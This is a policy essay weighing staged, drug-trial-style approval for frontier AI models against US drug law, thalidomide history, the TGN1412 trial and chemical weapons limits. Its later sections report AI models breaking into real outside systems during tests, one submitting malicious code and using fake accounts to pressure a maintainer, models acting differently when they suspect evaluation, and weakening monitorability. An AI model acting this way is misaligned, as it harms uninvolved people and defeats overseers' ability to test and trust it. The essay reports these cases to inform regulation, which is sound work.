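Frontier developers pay for training with money from investors and customers, so the biology policy's main threat, the loss of federal grants, means little to them. The government also learns about experiments before they begin from grant applications, which a company spending its own money doesn't file. Federal contracts might give officials some influence over the companies that hold them, but a company could give up its contracts. Congress would have to pass a law to make review compulsory for everyone, as it would for privately funded virus research.

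Some developers say they want legislation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices are no longer sufficient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and some control over the pace of the whole field. He opposes stopping development altogether because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are too great to give up.

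*How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes controlling when developers in a given country may build AIs above a specified capability level. This is a form of outcome test, and it has the same difficulty, because someone must estimate what a model will be able to do before the developer builds it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Liability covers privately funded work and doesn't require a permit system. Both writers think liability is not enough on its own. Courts usually get involved only after the damage has happened.

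### Who would review, and what would it cost safety research?

An independent panel for AI would be hard to staff, because many of the people best qualified to judge a frontier model work for companies that build them. Anthropic's policy excludes outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic also says reviewers should not depend entirely on the goodwill of AI companies for their income. It concedes that no well-established organisations exist for this kind of review.

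METR has come closest with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it extensive access but kept the right to redact what it published. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on missing material, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A government panel bound by secrecy might be able to use all the evidence in its decisions, although the public would still not see it. The panel would also need good security, because *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing out dangerous abilities can themselves be sensitive.

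Safety researchers have reason to fear such a panel. A university group that builds a flawed model in order to study the flaw would have to say so in its application, while a company training a better programming tool could truthfully say it seeks nothing dangerous. Reviewers who looked mainly at what the work "seeks" would reject the group's project and approve the company's, though the company's model might be far more dangerous. Even a favourable decision could take 90 days on the biology panel's timetable, and by then the model under study might be out of date.

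People who favour review can answer that an experiment can be dangerous even when its purpose is safety research. A company that trains a model to hack as well as possible, in order to measure the risk, ends up with a model that is very good at hacking. During tests in 2026, several companies' models broke into real outside systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* accepts that deliberately harmful training can yield useful insights, but suggests that for advanced systems it may be prudent only with strict safety procedures, oversight and responsible sharing of the results.

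A sensible compromise would exempt from review experiments on models no more capable than those anyone can already download. A flawed copy of such a model adds little danger, because an attacker could make the same one. For stronger models, a panel could approve a laboratory's general precautions once and then inspect its work, instead of ruling on each experiment. This would exempt most university research and focus review on the few companies with the most capable models.

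The exemption would widen with each stronger open-weight release, so someone would have to keep checking whether the freely available models had themselves become dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a high level of risk even if no single release looked like a big step.

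## How does drug law let an unapproved product be tested on people?

US drug law, which some people want to copy for AI models, forbids companies from shipping a new drug until the government has approved it. It exempts trials that meet strict conditions, mainly about how many people will take the drug and whether they have agreed to the risk.

### The ban and the exemption

Section 505 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bans anyone from sending a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. Congress passed the ban in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The current wording is in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants evidence from trials before it approves a drug, but a company can hardly run trials without shipping the drug to doctors. Section 505(i)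 therefore requires the government to write rules exempting drugs from the ban while qualified experts investigate them.

A company claims the exemption by filing an investigational new drug application (IND). Once the IND is in effect, the company may ship the drug for use in trials without the approval it would need for sale. The detailed rules are in *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

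The IND falls between the conditional exemptions and the permits of chemicals law. The company must file it before starting a trial, so the FDA learns of the trial in advance but doesn't have to formally approve it. If the FDA has not objected within 30 days, the trial may normally begin.

### Thalidomide and the reform of 1962

Until 1962, companies had few duties when they tested a drug on people. They had to label it as investigational and give it to qualified experts, but they did not have to tell the FDA about a trial before it began.

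In September 1960 the Cincinnati drug company Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before, because her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, the drug would be approved automatically.

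Kelsey kept objecting. In recollections published by the FDA, she describes many of the doctors' reports in the application as testimonials rather than scientific studies. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for some time. She asked Merrell how the drug might affect an unborn child, and the company had no adequate study of this. In November the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide because doctors suspected that it caused severe birth defects, including missing or shortened limbs. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with defects attributed to the drug, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

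Kelsey had kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but Merrell had been giving it to doctors as an investigational drug. When she asked which doctors had it, the company listed 30 or 40. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported in 1962 that the true number, by the company's own count, was 1,231. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia estimates that these doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. Merrell had told some of the doctors that the drug was about to go on sale and that they need not bother much about keeping records. Many patients did not know that they were taking an unapproved drug.

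The poor records and the secrecy made it hard to get the tablets back. Merrell's first warning, in December 1961, went to only 37 American doctors, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. The FDA got the full list of doctors the following April and sent inspectors to each one. Kelsey writes that the agency linked ten American births to tablets from the trials and at least seven to tablets obtained overseas. Her breakdown is more reliable than accounts that blame the trials for all 17, because she worked on the case. She thought the count might be incomplete, since nobody knew how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug had caused.

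Handing out so many tablets did not even produce useful knowledge. A German doctor looking for the cause of the defects had been led to believe that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States. He wrote to American medical centres to ask whether they had seen any such defects, and only Cincinnati reported cases, so he concluded that thalidomide could not be the cause.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to pass a drug reform bill when The Washington Post put Kelsey's story on its front page in July 1962. That autumn, Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. The amendments and regulations issued in 1963 required companies to send the FDA their safety evidence and trial plans before giving a drug to anyone. Companies also had to name the doctors taking part and report alarming side effects. At the last minute, Senator Jacob Javits had added a requirement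 that patients give consent. Before selling a drug, companies now had to prove that it worked, and a drug no longer counted as approved just because the FDA had not responded.

### Before the first dose

A company can study a drug in test tubes or laboratory animals without an IND or any other advance filing. It must label the drug as not for use in humans, take care to ship only to recipients that regularly do such tests, and keep records of each shipment for two years. The FDA may inspect those records and can stop the shipments if the work is unsafe or is not real research. Chemicals law sets similar conditions for commercial research.

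Before testing the drug on people, the company needs enough laboratory and animal evidence to conclude that a trial would be reasonably safe. This evidence goes into the IND, along with a description of how the company makes the drug, anything known about its effects on people, and a plan for each study. The plan for a first trial may be fairly short, but it must estimate how many people will take part and describe how the researchers will set the doses and what they will monitor to keep participants safe.

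An institutional review board examines the plan, either while the FDA has the file or afterwards. The board is an ethics committee that must include at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other connection to the institution. The trial cannot begin without the board's approval, and the board continues to review the trial once it is under way.

Each participant must then give informed consent. Researchers must explain that the treatment is experimental, what risks they foresee, what other treatments exist, and that anyone may refuse or leave without penalty. There are narrow exceptions, such as for some emergency research on patients who are unconscious and cannot consent in time. Such a trial needs its own IND and the FDA's written authorisation, so it cannot begin just because the FDA has not objected within 30 days.

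### Three phases

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials, which may overlap. The table gives typical numbers from the eCFR, which are not legal limits.

| Phase | People | What researchers want to learn | What the FDA looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 healthy volunteers or patients | How the body handles the drug, and what side effects appear as the dose rises | Safety |
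| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug works against the disease, and its common short-term side effects | Safety and the scientific quality of the trial |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | Safety and the scientific quality of the trial |

The 30-day wait applies to the original IND. A company can start a further study under the same IND as soon as it has sent the FDA a new plan and the ethics board has approved it. The FDA can still intervene. It offers companies a meeting at the end of phase 2 to discuss whether it is safe to proceed to phase 3, but does not require one.

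The company must also submit any change that significantly affects participants' safety, such as a higher dose or many more participants, and get the ethics board's approval before making it. If participants are in immediate danger, researchers may change the plan at once to protect them and report the change afterwards.

### Reporting harm and stopping a trial

If a participant dies or nearly dies from a suspected, unexpected reaction to the drug, the company must tell the FDA within seven days of learning about it. For other serious and unexpected suspected reactions, it has 15 days from deciding that the case qualifies for reporting, and it must also warn every doctor testing the drug. A reaction counts as unexpected if it is more severe than those listed in the company's safety information. For example, the death of liver tissue would be unexpected if the company had listed only raised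 liver enzymes.

The 15-day rule also covers signs of significant risk from animal tests, other companies' studies and foreign reports. The rule would have required Merrell to promptly report any evidence it received from Europe that thalidomide damaged nerves.

The FDA can stop a trial with a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends one that is running. It may impose a hold if participants face an unreasonable and significant risk, even one they are willing to take. It may also do so if the researchers are not qualified or the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risks. In phases 2 and 3, it may also stop a trial whose design is clearly too poor to answer its question.

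An FDA official can impose a hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. The researchers may not recruit anyone else, and they should take existing participants off the drug unless the FDA allows treatment to continue for the participants' safety. The trial cannot resume until the FDA agrees. For more serious failures, the agency can end the IND, and the company must recall or dispose of its unused supplies.

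### Keeping a trial from becoming a sale

Merrell had used a supposed trial to introduce doctors to a product it expected to sell. Companies may no longer promote an investigational drug as safe or effective, although scientists remain free to publish and discuss their findings. Companies also may not sell the drug commercially, test market it, or prolong a trial once they have enough data to apply for approval. Chemicals law is more lenient about test marketing, because a company can apply for permission to do it with a new chemical.

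Companies need the FDA's written permission to charge trial participants for a drug. They must show that the drug may offer a significant advantage over existing treatments, that the trial's data are essential, and that the drug is so expensive that they could not run the trial without charging. Even then, they may recover only direct costs, such as ingredients and shipping, and not development costs. An independent accountant must approve the calculation. A company therefore has little reason to keep a drug in trials for the income.

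### Studies of drugs already on sale

Doctors in the United States may prescribe an approved drug for a condition that is not on its label, and the IND rules do not apply to this kind of ordinary medical care. When doctors experiment with a drug already on sale, they need no IND if the study meets five conditions:

- The company will not use the results to support a new use or another significant change to the label.
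- If it is a prescription drug, the company will not use the results to support a significant change in its advertising.
- The dose, the way of giving the drug and the choice of patients do not significantly increase the risk.
- An ethics board has reviewed the study, and the participants give informed consent.
- Nobody promotes the drug for the use under study.

Suppose a hospital compares two approved blood-pressure pills at their usual doses, only to find out which its patients tolerate better. It does not need an investigational new drug application (IND), and the FDA would not accept one. The hospital would need an IND if it doubled the dose of one pill and that significantly raised the risk. It would also need one if it kept the usual doses but a manufacturer wanted to use the results to get its pill approved for migraine. The exemption therefore depends partly on the study's purpose,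 but the limit on added risk applies whatever the purpose.

### Patients who cannot join a trial

A patient may be too ill to qualify for a trial, or live too far from one. The FDA can let such patients have an unapproved drug through expanded access, which is meant to treat people rather than to collect data. The patient must have a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative, and the possible benefit must justify the risk. The FDA must also decide that supplying the drug will not interfere with the trials needed for approval. Otherwise patients might avoid trials in which they could receive a placebo, and researchers might be unable to find out whether the drug works.

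The FDA requires more evidence as more patients receive an unapproved drug. For a single patient, the doctor must judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous than the disease. For a larger group, there must be enough evidence of safety to justify a trial of about the same size. Widespread use for a serious disease usually requires results from phase 3, but the FDA may accept less when patients are likely to die within months. In an emergency, an FDA official can authorise treatment by telephone, and the paperwork is due within 15 working days. Consent and ethics review are still required, and the company has to report serious harm.

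In 2018 Congress created a second route, usually called Right to Try, that does not require the FDA's permission. The version of the law on GovInfo requires the drug to have completed a phase 1 trial. The patient must have exhausted the approved treatments, be unable to join a trial and consent in writing. The doctor who certifies this may not take payment from the manufacturer for doing so. Under either route, the company can refuse to supply the drug.

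### Six volunteers in London

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The drug was an antibody that stimulated the immune system, and its developer, the German company TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and arthritis. Six of the men received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated.

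The researchers gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, too quickly to see how the first man would react. All six men who received the drug suffered a violent immune reaction, and their organs began to fail. They survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. Both the British regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. Later research suggested that the tests on monkeys had not predicted the reaction because some of the monkeys' immune cells lacked the molecule the drug acts on in people.

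An expert group set up by the British government recommended that researchers give a risky new drug to one person first and wait before treating the next. It also advised them to base the first dose on the smallest amount that might affect people, as well as on the amount animals could tolerate. European guidance adopted similar advice in 2007. Neither precaution requires researchers to predict the particular harm. If the researchers in the London trial had waited after treating the first man, they would probably have injured one man instead of six.

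### The European Union's version

The EU Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, requires authorisation for each trial, including an ethics review. A company files one application for all the EU countries where it wants to run the trial. One country leads the scientific assessment, and each country separately reviews matters such as consent forms and the suitability of hospitals. Authorisation takes up to about 60 days if the authorities have no questions, and longer if they do. The deadlines for reporting serious reactions are similar to the American ones, and national authorities can suspend a trial or withdraw its authorisation. The rules are lighter for trials that use approved drugs and add little risk. EU countries must also ensure that injured participants can get compensation, whereas the American rules generally require only that researchers tell participants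 whether any is available.

### Do the rules take too long?

The FDA argues that the American system is too slow. Its *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) states that phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. Most of the delay comes from sources other than the 30-day wait. Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* reports that companies typically spend more than a year preparing an IND after their preliminary meeting with the agency. The FDA believes that many send more data than it needs because they fear a clinical hold. Hospital contracts and recruitment cause further delays, so the gap with China does not measure how much time the safety rules add.

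In September the FDA (2026) opened a pilot programme in which it will review parts of an IND as companies finish them. Outside research institutions will help companies prepare, and ethics boards are expected to review trials at the same time as the FDA, according to Nguyen. The FDA plans to choose the pilot's participants by 18 December 2026. The FDA will still decide whether each trial may proceed, and the pilot does not remove the need for consent.

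### Why the exemption is defensible

The exemption is defensible because few people are exposed at first, they have agreed to the risk, and someone can stop the trial. Limiting how many people are exposed matters most when the experts are wrong. The TGN1412 trial had passed every review and the drug still proved dangerous, but only six people received it. Merrell gave thalidomide to thousands before anyone had properly studied its effects in pregnancy.

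Consent does not fully protect the people a drug trial puts at risk. Prisoners may not feel free to refuse, and Kelsey, who later inspected drug studies in prisons, knew that these studies were often poorly run. An unborn child cannot consent to a risk its mother accepts. The FDA and the ethics board therefore have reason to limit the danger even when volunteers are willing. Still, most drugs harm only the people who take them, so researchers can usually ask everyone at risk for consent.

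The FDA's power to stop a trial depends on knowing who has the drug. Even after the 1962 reform, companies distributed DMSO widely, and the FDA again learned afterwards which doctors had received it. Kelsey's branch began with two or three hundred INDs and only 12 or 13 doctors to review them. This load was one reason the FDA reorganised the work in about 1965 or 1966. Her later unit visited researchers to check their records, and the agency could bar those who broke the rules from receiving investigational drugs. When the records are good, the FDA can cut off the supply and have the company collect what is left.

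## Could models be tried out in stages, as drugs are?

In a staged trial of an AI model, much as in a drug trial, a few testers would use the model first, more people would follow as evidence of its safety accumulated, and an official could stop the trial if something went wrong. Parts of this would suit frontier models well. But the drug rules also rely on the consent of the people at risk and on trial results that predict what happens later, and neither is dependable for AI.

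### The case for stages

Reviewers who apply an outcome test have to forecast what a model will be able to do, and they often can't. A staged trial helps even when the forecast is wrong, because the surprise comes while few people are using the model.

Stages also give a regulator leverage. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), based on a workshop of drug and AI experts, argues that companies have most reason to cooperate before approval, because they cannot sell the drug without it. By contrast, large technology companies can treat a fine as a routine cost. The FDA has less power over a company once its drug is on sale. The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites a study of drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out follow-up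 studies.

Carpenter adds that drug companies bring one product after another to the same agency, so even a profitable company has reason to behave well. Frontier developers would be in a similar position, since they release new models every few months.

A trial can also show whether a product works. AI Now credits the FDA with making drugs better understood, because companies had to study their products to get them approved. AI Now wants AI developers to prove that their systems are beneficial as well as safe. In the invented project, the 50 partners could count how many real flaws the model found, how many of its repairs worked and how often it broke something. Nobody can judge whether the benefit justifies the risk without such figures.

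AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks FDA methods suit particular applications better than general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. For general-purpose models, it suggests learning from financial regulators, who watch for risks to a whole system.

### Why a model is harder to put on trial

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) concludes that drug-style approval would fit frontier AI badly if governments copied it too simply. The product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks may spread, and many organisations share the work of building and using a model. Carpenter explains the reasoning in more detail in an earlier solo essay, which he marked as preliminary.

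A drug molecule stays the same from the first human trial to sale, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. Models change quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and by mid-November had followed it with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Outsiders can also alter some models cheaply with further training, and Carpenter asks which altered versions would count as new products.

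The same model can perform differently depending on how people run it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that some models do better on many tasks when they have more time to think, and that a system's abilities depend partly on the software around the model. The paper therefore favors regulating large developers instead of individual models. A trial system could borrow this idea by approving a company's procedure for testing and releasing new versions, and requiring a new trial only for a major change.

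A deeper problem is that the harms of frontier AI are less well understood than those of drugs. Drug regulators usually know what to look for. Doctors can detect liver damage, count the cases and say what is likely to follow. Nobody has a complete list of the catastrophes frontier AI could cause, let alone their probabilities. A trial with 300 users may show how often a model gives bad advice, but it provides little evidence about a failure that happens once in a billion uses and shuts down a power grid.

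Carpenter suggests that regulators supplement statistics with war games and invented scenarios, so they do not assume the worst past disaster is the worst possible one. He also warns that a horrifying scenario should not automatically lead to the strictest rule.

A drug that fails its trials does little harm once it is shelved, but someone could steal a shelved model and use it. And if a country with lax rules attracts developers, their models may endanger people in stricter countries. Carpenter therefore thinks international agreement on the rules would matter far more for AI than for medicine.

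Finally, drug regulation relies on doctors, who must act in their patients' interest. No comparable profession stands between AI developers and the public, and a company that adapts someone else's model may add new risks.

Despite these difficulties, Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether. They expect better testing methods and experience with other AI rules to overcome some of them. Carpenter suggests that a government could start by requiring developers to register their models, and could use reports of harmful events to learn which harms recur. American drug law developed similarly. From 1906 until the ban of 1938, the government could act only against drugs already on sale.

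He also sees possible uses for surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the result people care about. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. For a model, the measurement might be how easily testers can get round its safeguards. The report *Certified Safe* (2024) favours seriously considering approval for frontier AI and recommends several preparatory steps before any government attempts it.

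### The people at risk are not the people in the trial

The hypothetical project resembles a three-phase drug trial in that more people use the model at each stage, but the model could harm a large group of people from early on.

| Step | Who uses the model | Who else it could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | A small team of testers | The owners of any outside system it can reach |
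| Six months of internal use | Employees | The same people, and customers who run software it wrote |
| Partner programme | Security staff at 50 organisations | The partners' customers, and anyone who runs the same flawed software |
| General release | Anyone | Almost anyone |

A test in July 2026 showed that a model with no customers can still affect outsiders. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, who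 had not volunteered for the test, to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Volunteers in a drug trial give informed consent and bear most of the risk themselves. Trying out a model can endanger people who never agreed to it, such as the victims of a cyberattack by the model, while the company and its partners benefit. AI Now draws a related distinction between the users of an AI system and its subjects, such as an employer that buys hiring software and the applicants the software screens. A cyberattack victim has even less connection to the system than those applicants, because she may not have been anyone's intended target.

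The number of users is therefore a poor measure of exposure for a model with dangerous cyber abilities. A better measure would be which systems the model can reach and what it can do there without a person's approval. A regulator could first let the invented company test the model on isolated computers, then on the partners' own systems with staff approving each change, and only later let the model act alone. The early stages would then limit both the number of customers and the danger to outsiders.

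### Could public consent or insurance stand in?

Drug law has a partial precedent for group consent. Before American researchers may test an emergency treatment on patients who cannot consent, they must normally consult representatives of the community where the trial will take place and publicly disclose their plans. This works for the area around a hospital, but a frontier model's community would be everyone whose bank, employer or electricity company uses vulnerable software.

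An elected legislature could accept the risk on the public's behalf, as it does when it permits nuclear power stations. That would at least make someone answerable for the decision. But unlike volunteers in a drug trial, individuals could not refuse the risk, and people in other countries would have no vote.

Giving notice is more practical. The invented company could warn the flawed software's maintainers and give them time to fix it before more users get the model. The partners could also consent to tests on their own systems, but they could not consent for others who run the same software.

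An AI law could extend the EU's compensation rule for injured trial participants to people outside the trial by requiring developers to carry insurance. An insurer would have its own reasons to inspect a developer's precautions, and it could refuse cover. AI Now describes a similar check in medicine, where health insurers can decline to pay for a drug they consider unhelpful even after the FDA has approved it.

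Compulsory insurance would be difficult to price. Carpenter explains that even the simplest insurance model needs an estimate of how much each accident will cost, which requires knowing something about what can go wrong. An insurer could probably estimate the cost of a hospital losing its computers for a week, but it would struggle with an attack on software that thousands of hospitals share, because all the claims would arrive together and might exceed its reserves. Compulsory insurance could help victims of limited accidents, but it would not justify exposing people to a catastrophe that nobody could pay for.

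### Models that suspect a test

A trial is useful only if the product behaves roughly the same way afterwards. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. Anthropic used a narrower measure, looking inside the model for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the model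 behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

Experiments on the effect have produced mixed results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. But telling it the test's true purpose moved its scores substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved them substantially in the other. A model's conduct may therefore depend more on what it believes the examiner wants than on whether it believes it is being tested.

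*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, which took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% after the researcher added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

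A model that thinks it is in a test also does not always behave well. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model seems to have thought nothing was real.

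Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In UK AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognising the test. A regulator would need to know which explanation is right before deciding whether the newer models could move to the next stage.

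A model may learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them, even if nobody intends it to. Drug trials have no close equivalent. Trial patients may differ from later ones, and people who know they are getting a new medicine may feel better for that reason alone, which is why researchers give some patients a placebo. But a pill that damages the liver will do so whether or not anyone is recording the results. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison, because their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, although Volkswagen's engineers designed it to do that.

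Staging can reduce the problem, because the model does real work in the later stages. At each stage, a developer could compare the model's conduct in tests with its conduct in use and hold back wider release if the two diverged. Hsu and Arnesen say they are starting to track this gap. The comparison requires seeing what a model does in real use, which is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

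### Staged release in 2026

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.

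The 30 days resemble the wait before a first drug trial, but the FDA can block the trial during that wait. The order's section on frontier models states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance, and it sets no public standard that a model must meet before more people can use it.

Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI began what it called "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The preview was to include 20 partners, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access one customer at a time (Quartz, 2026).

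OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). No known published test result or threshold explains why it was safe enough to release the model to 20 partners in June and to the public 13 days later. Londoño's complaint about the lack of a public standard covered GPT-5.6 as well as Anthropic's Fable.

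Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning. Its *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted users get direct access to the more permissive Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports test results for both areas and explains that it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. After the year's incidents, it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but still released the model. Readers can follow the argument, but Anthropic alone decided that the evidence was good enough.

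Public agencies do not always get early access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September. It did not get Mythos 5 until September, five months after Anthropic had announced the first Mythos model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Neither Anthropic nor the European Commission has said which version of Mythos 5 the agency is testing. A bad enough result in a drug trial leads to a clinical hold, but it is unclear what would happen if ENISA's tests found a serious problem.

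### Would approval do more harm than good?

Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects companies to gain influence over any regulator that approves models, and politicians to use the regulator against firms they dislike. He considers this especially dangerous for AI because models produce speech. AI Now, which is far friendlier to regulation, shares part of the concern. Fees from drug companies help pay for the FDA's reviews, and the agency must account to those companies for its budget.

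These are good reasons to limit a regulator's discretion but weaker reasons to have no formal system, because in June the government restricted models without one. Londoño concedes that the FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and he wants Congress to replace the White House's improvised approach with clear rules and limits on officials' power. A law for staged trials could require published criteria for each stage, written reasons for a halt and a right of appeal. Some evidence about cyberattacks would have to stay secret, so a judge or outside expert with security clearance might need to review it.

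### The parts worth copying

The drug-trial practice of increasing exposure in stages suits AI models best if regulators measure what a model can access as well as how many people use it. It also requires developers to publish the weights last, because nobody can undo that step.

The reporting of serious events also transfers from drugs to AI, but a developer must look for the events. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found after it discovered more transcripts while preparing material for METR. A seven-day deadline like the one for drug deaths would not have applied during those months, because it starts only when the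 company learns of the event. An AI rule would also have to require complete logs, regular searches and access for outside checkers.

A halt is easy to enforce while the developer keeps the weights. The June export order showed how quickly a company can switch a model off. A proper hold would also specify what the company must fix before resuming, and it could stop risky uses while letting defenders continue essential repairs.

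Drug law's limits on commercial use matter most for the invented company's six months of internal use. A drug company may not sell a product under cover of a trial, but a ban on sales would not affect an AI company that uses its model to write its own software and build the next model. The rule would have to treat ordinary work as use, no matter who benefits. Some real work should still count as part of a trial, because it shows how the model behaves outside a test. The company could have a fixed number of employees do this work for a fixed period, with a plan for what they will measure. To continue after that, it would have to meet the requirements for the next stage.

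Staged trials of AI models would not have the individual consent that drug trials have, or give the confidence that a drug company gains from counting side effects in thousands of similar patients. A model that passed every stage could still fail in a way that no trial had tested. The exposure test is a good way to decide how fast a model's use may grow, but a regulator would need other evidence before allowing an irreversible step.

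## Would a limit on quantity separate research from production?

Chemical weapons law and EU chemicals law both use the weight of a chemical to help tell research from production. AI laws use a similar measure, the number of computing operations used to train a model. This count helps a regulator decide which companies to watch, but it is a poor guide to when research ends, and a fixed threshold goes out of date within a year or two.

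### Nerve agents by the gram

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but not every use of the chemicals in them. For example, a defence laboratory needs real nerve agent to test gas masks. The treaty lists the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, in Schedule 1. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets a country make or keep these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts those purposes justify. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total for these purposes at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

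Smaller limits apply to individual sites.

| Site | Limit per year | Purposes | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | The national limit of one tonne | All four | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | 10 kilograms | Protective | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | More than 100 grams, up to 10 kilograms each | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Yes |
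| Laboratories | Less than 100 grams each | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | No |

The annex also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. A government that later decided to make an arsenal would therefore have to rebuild the plant first.

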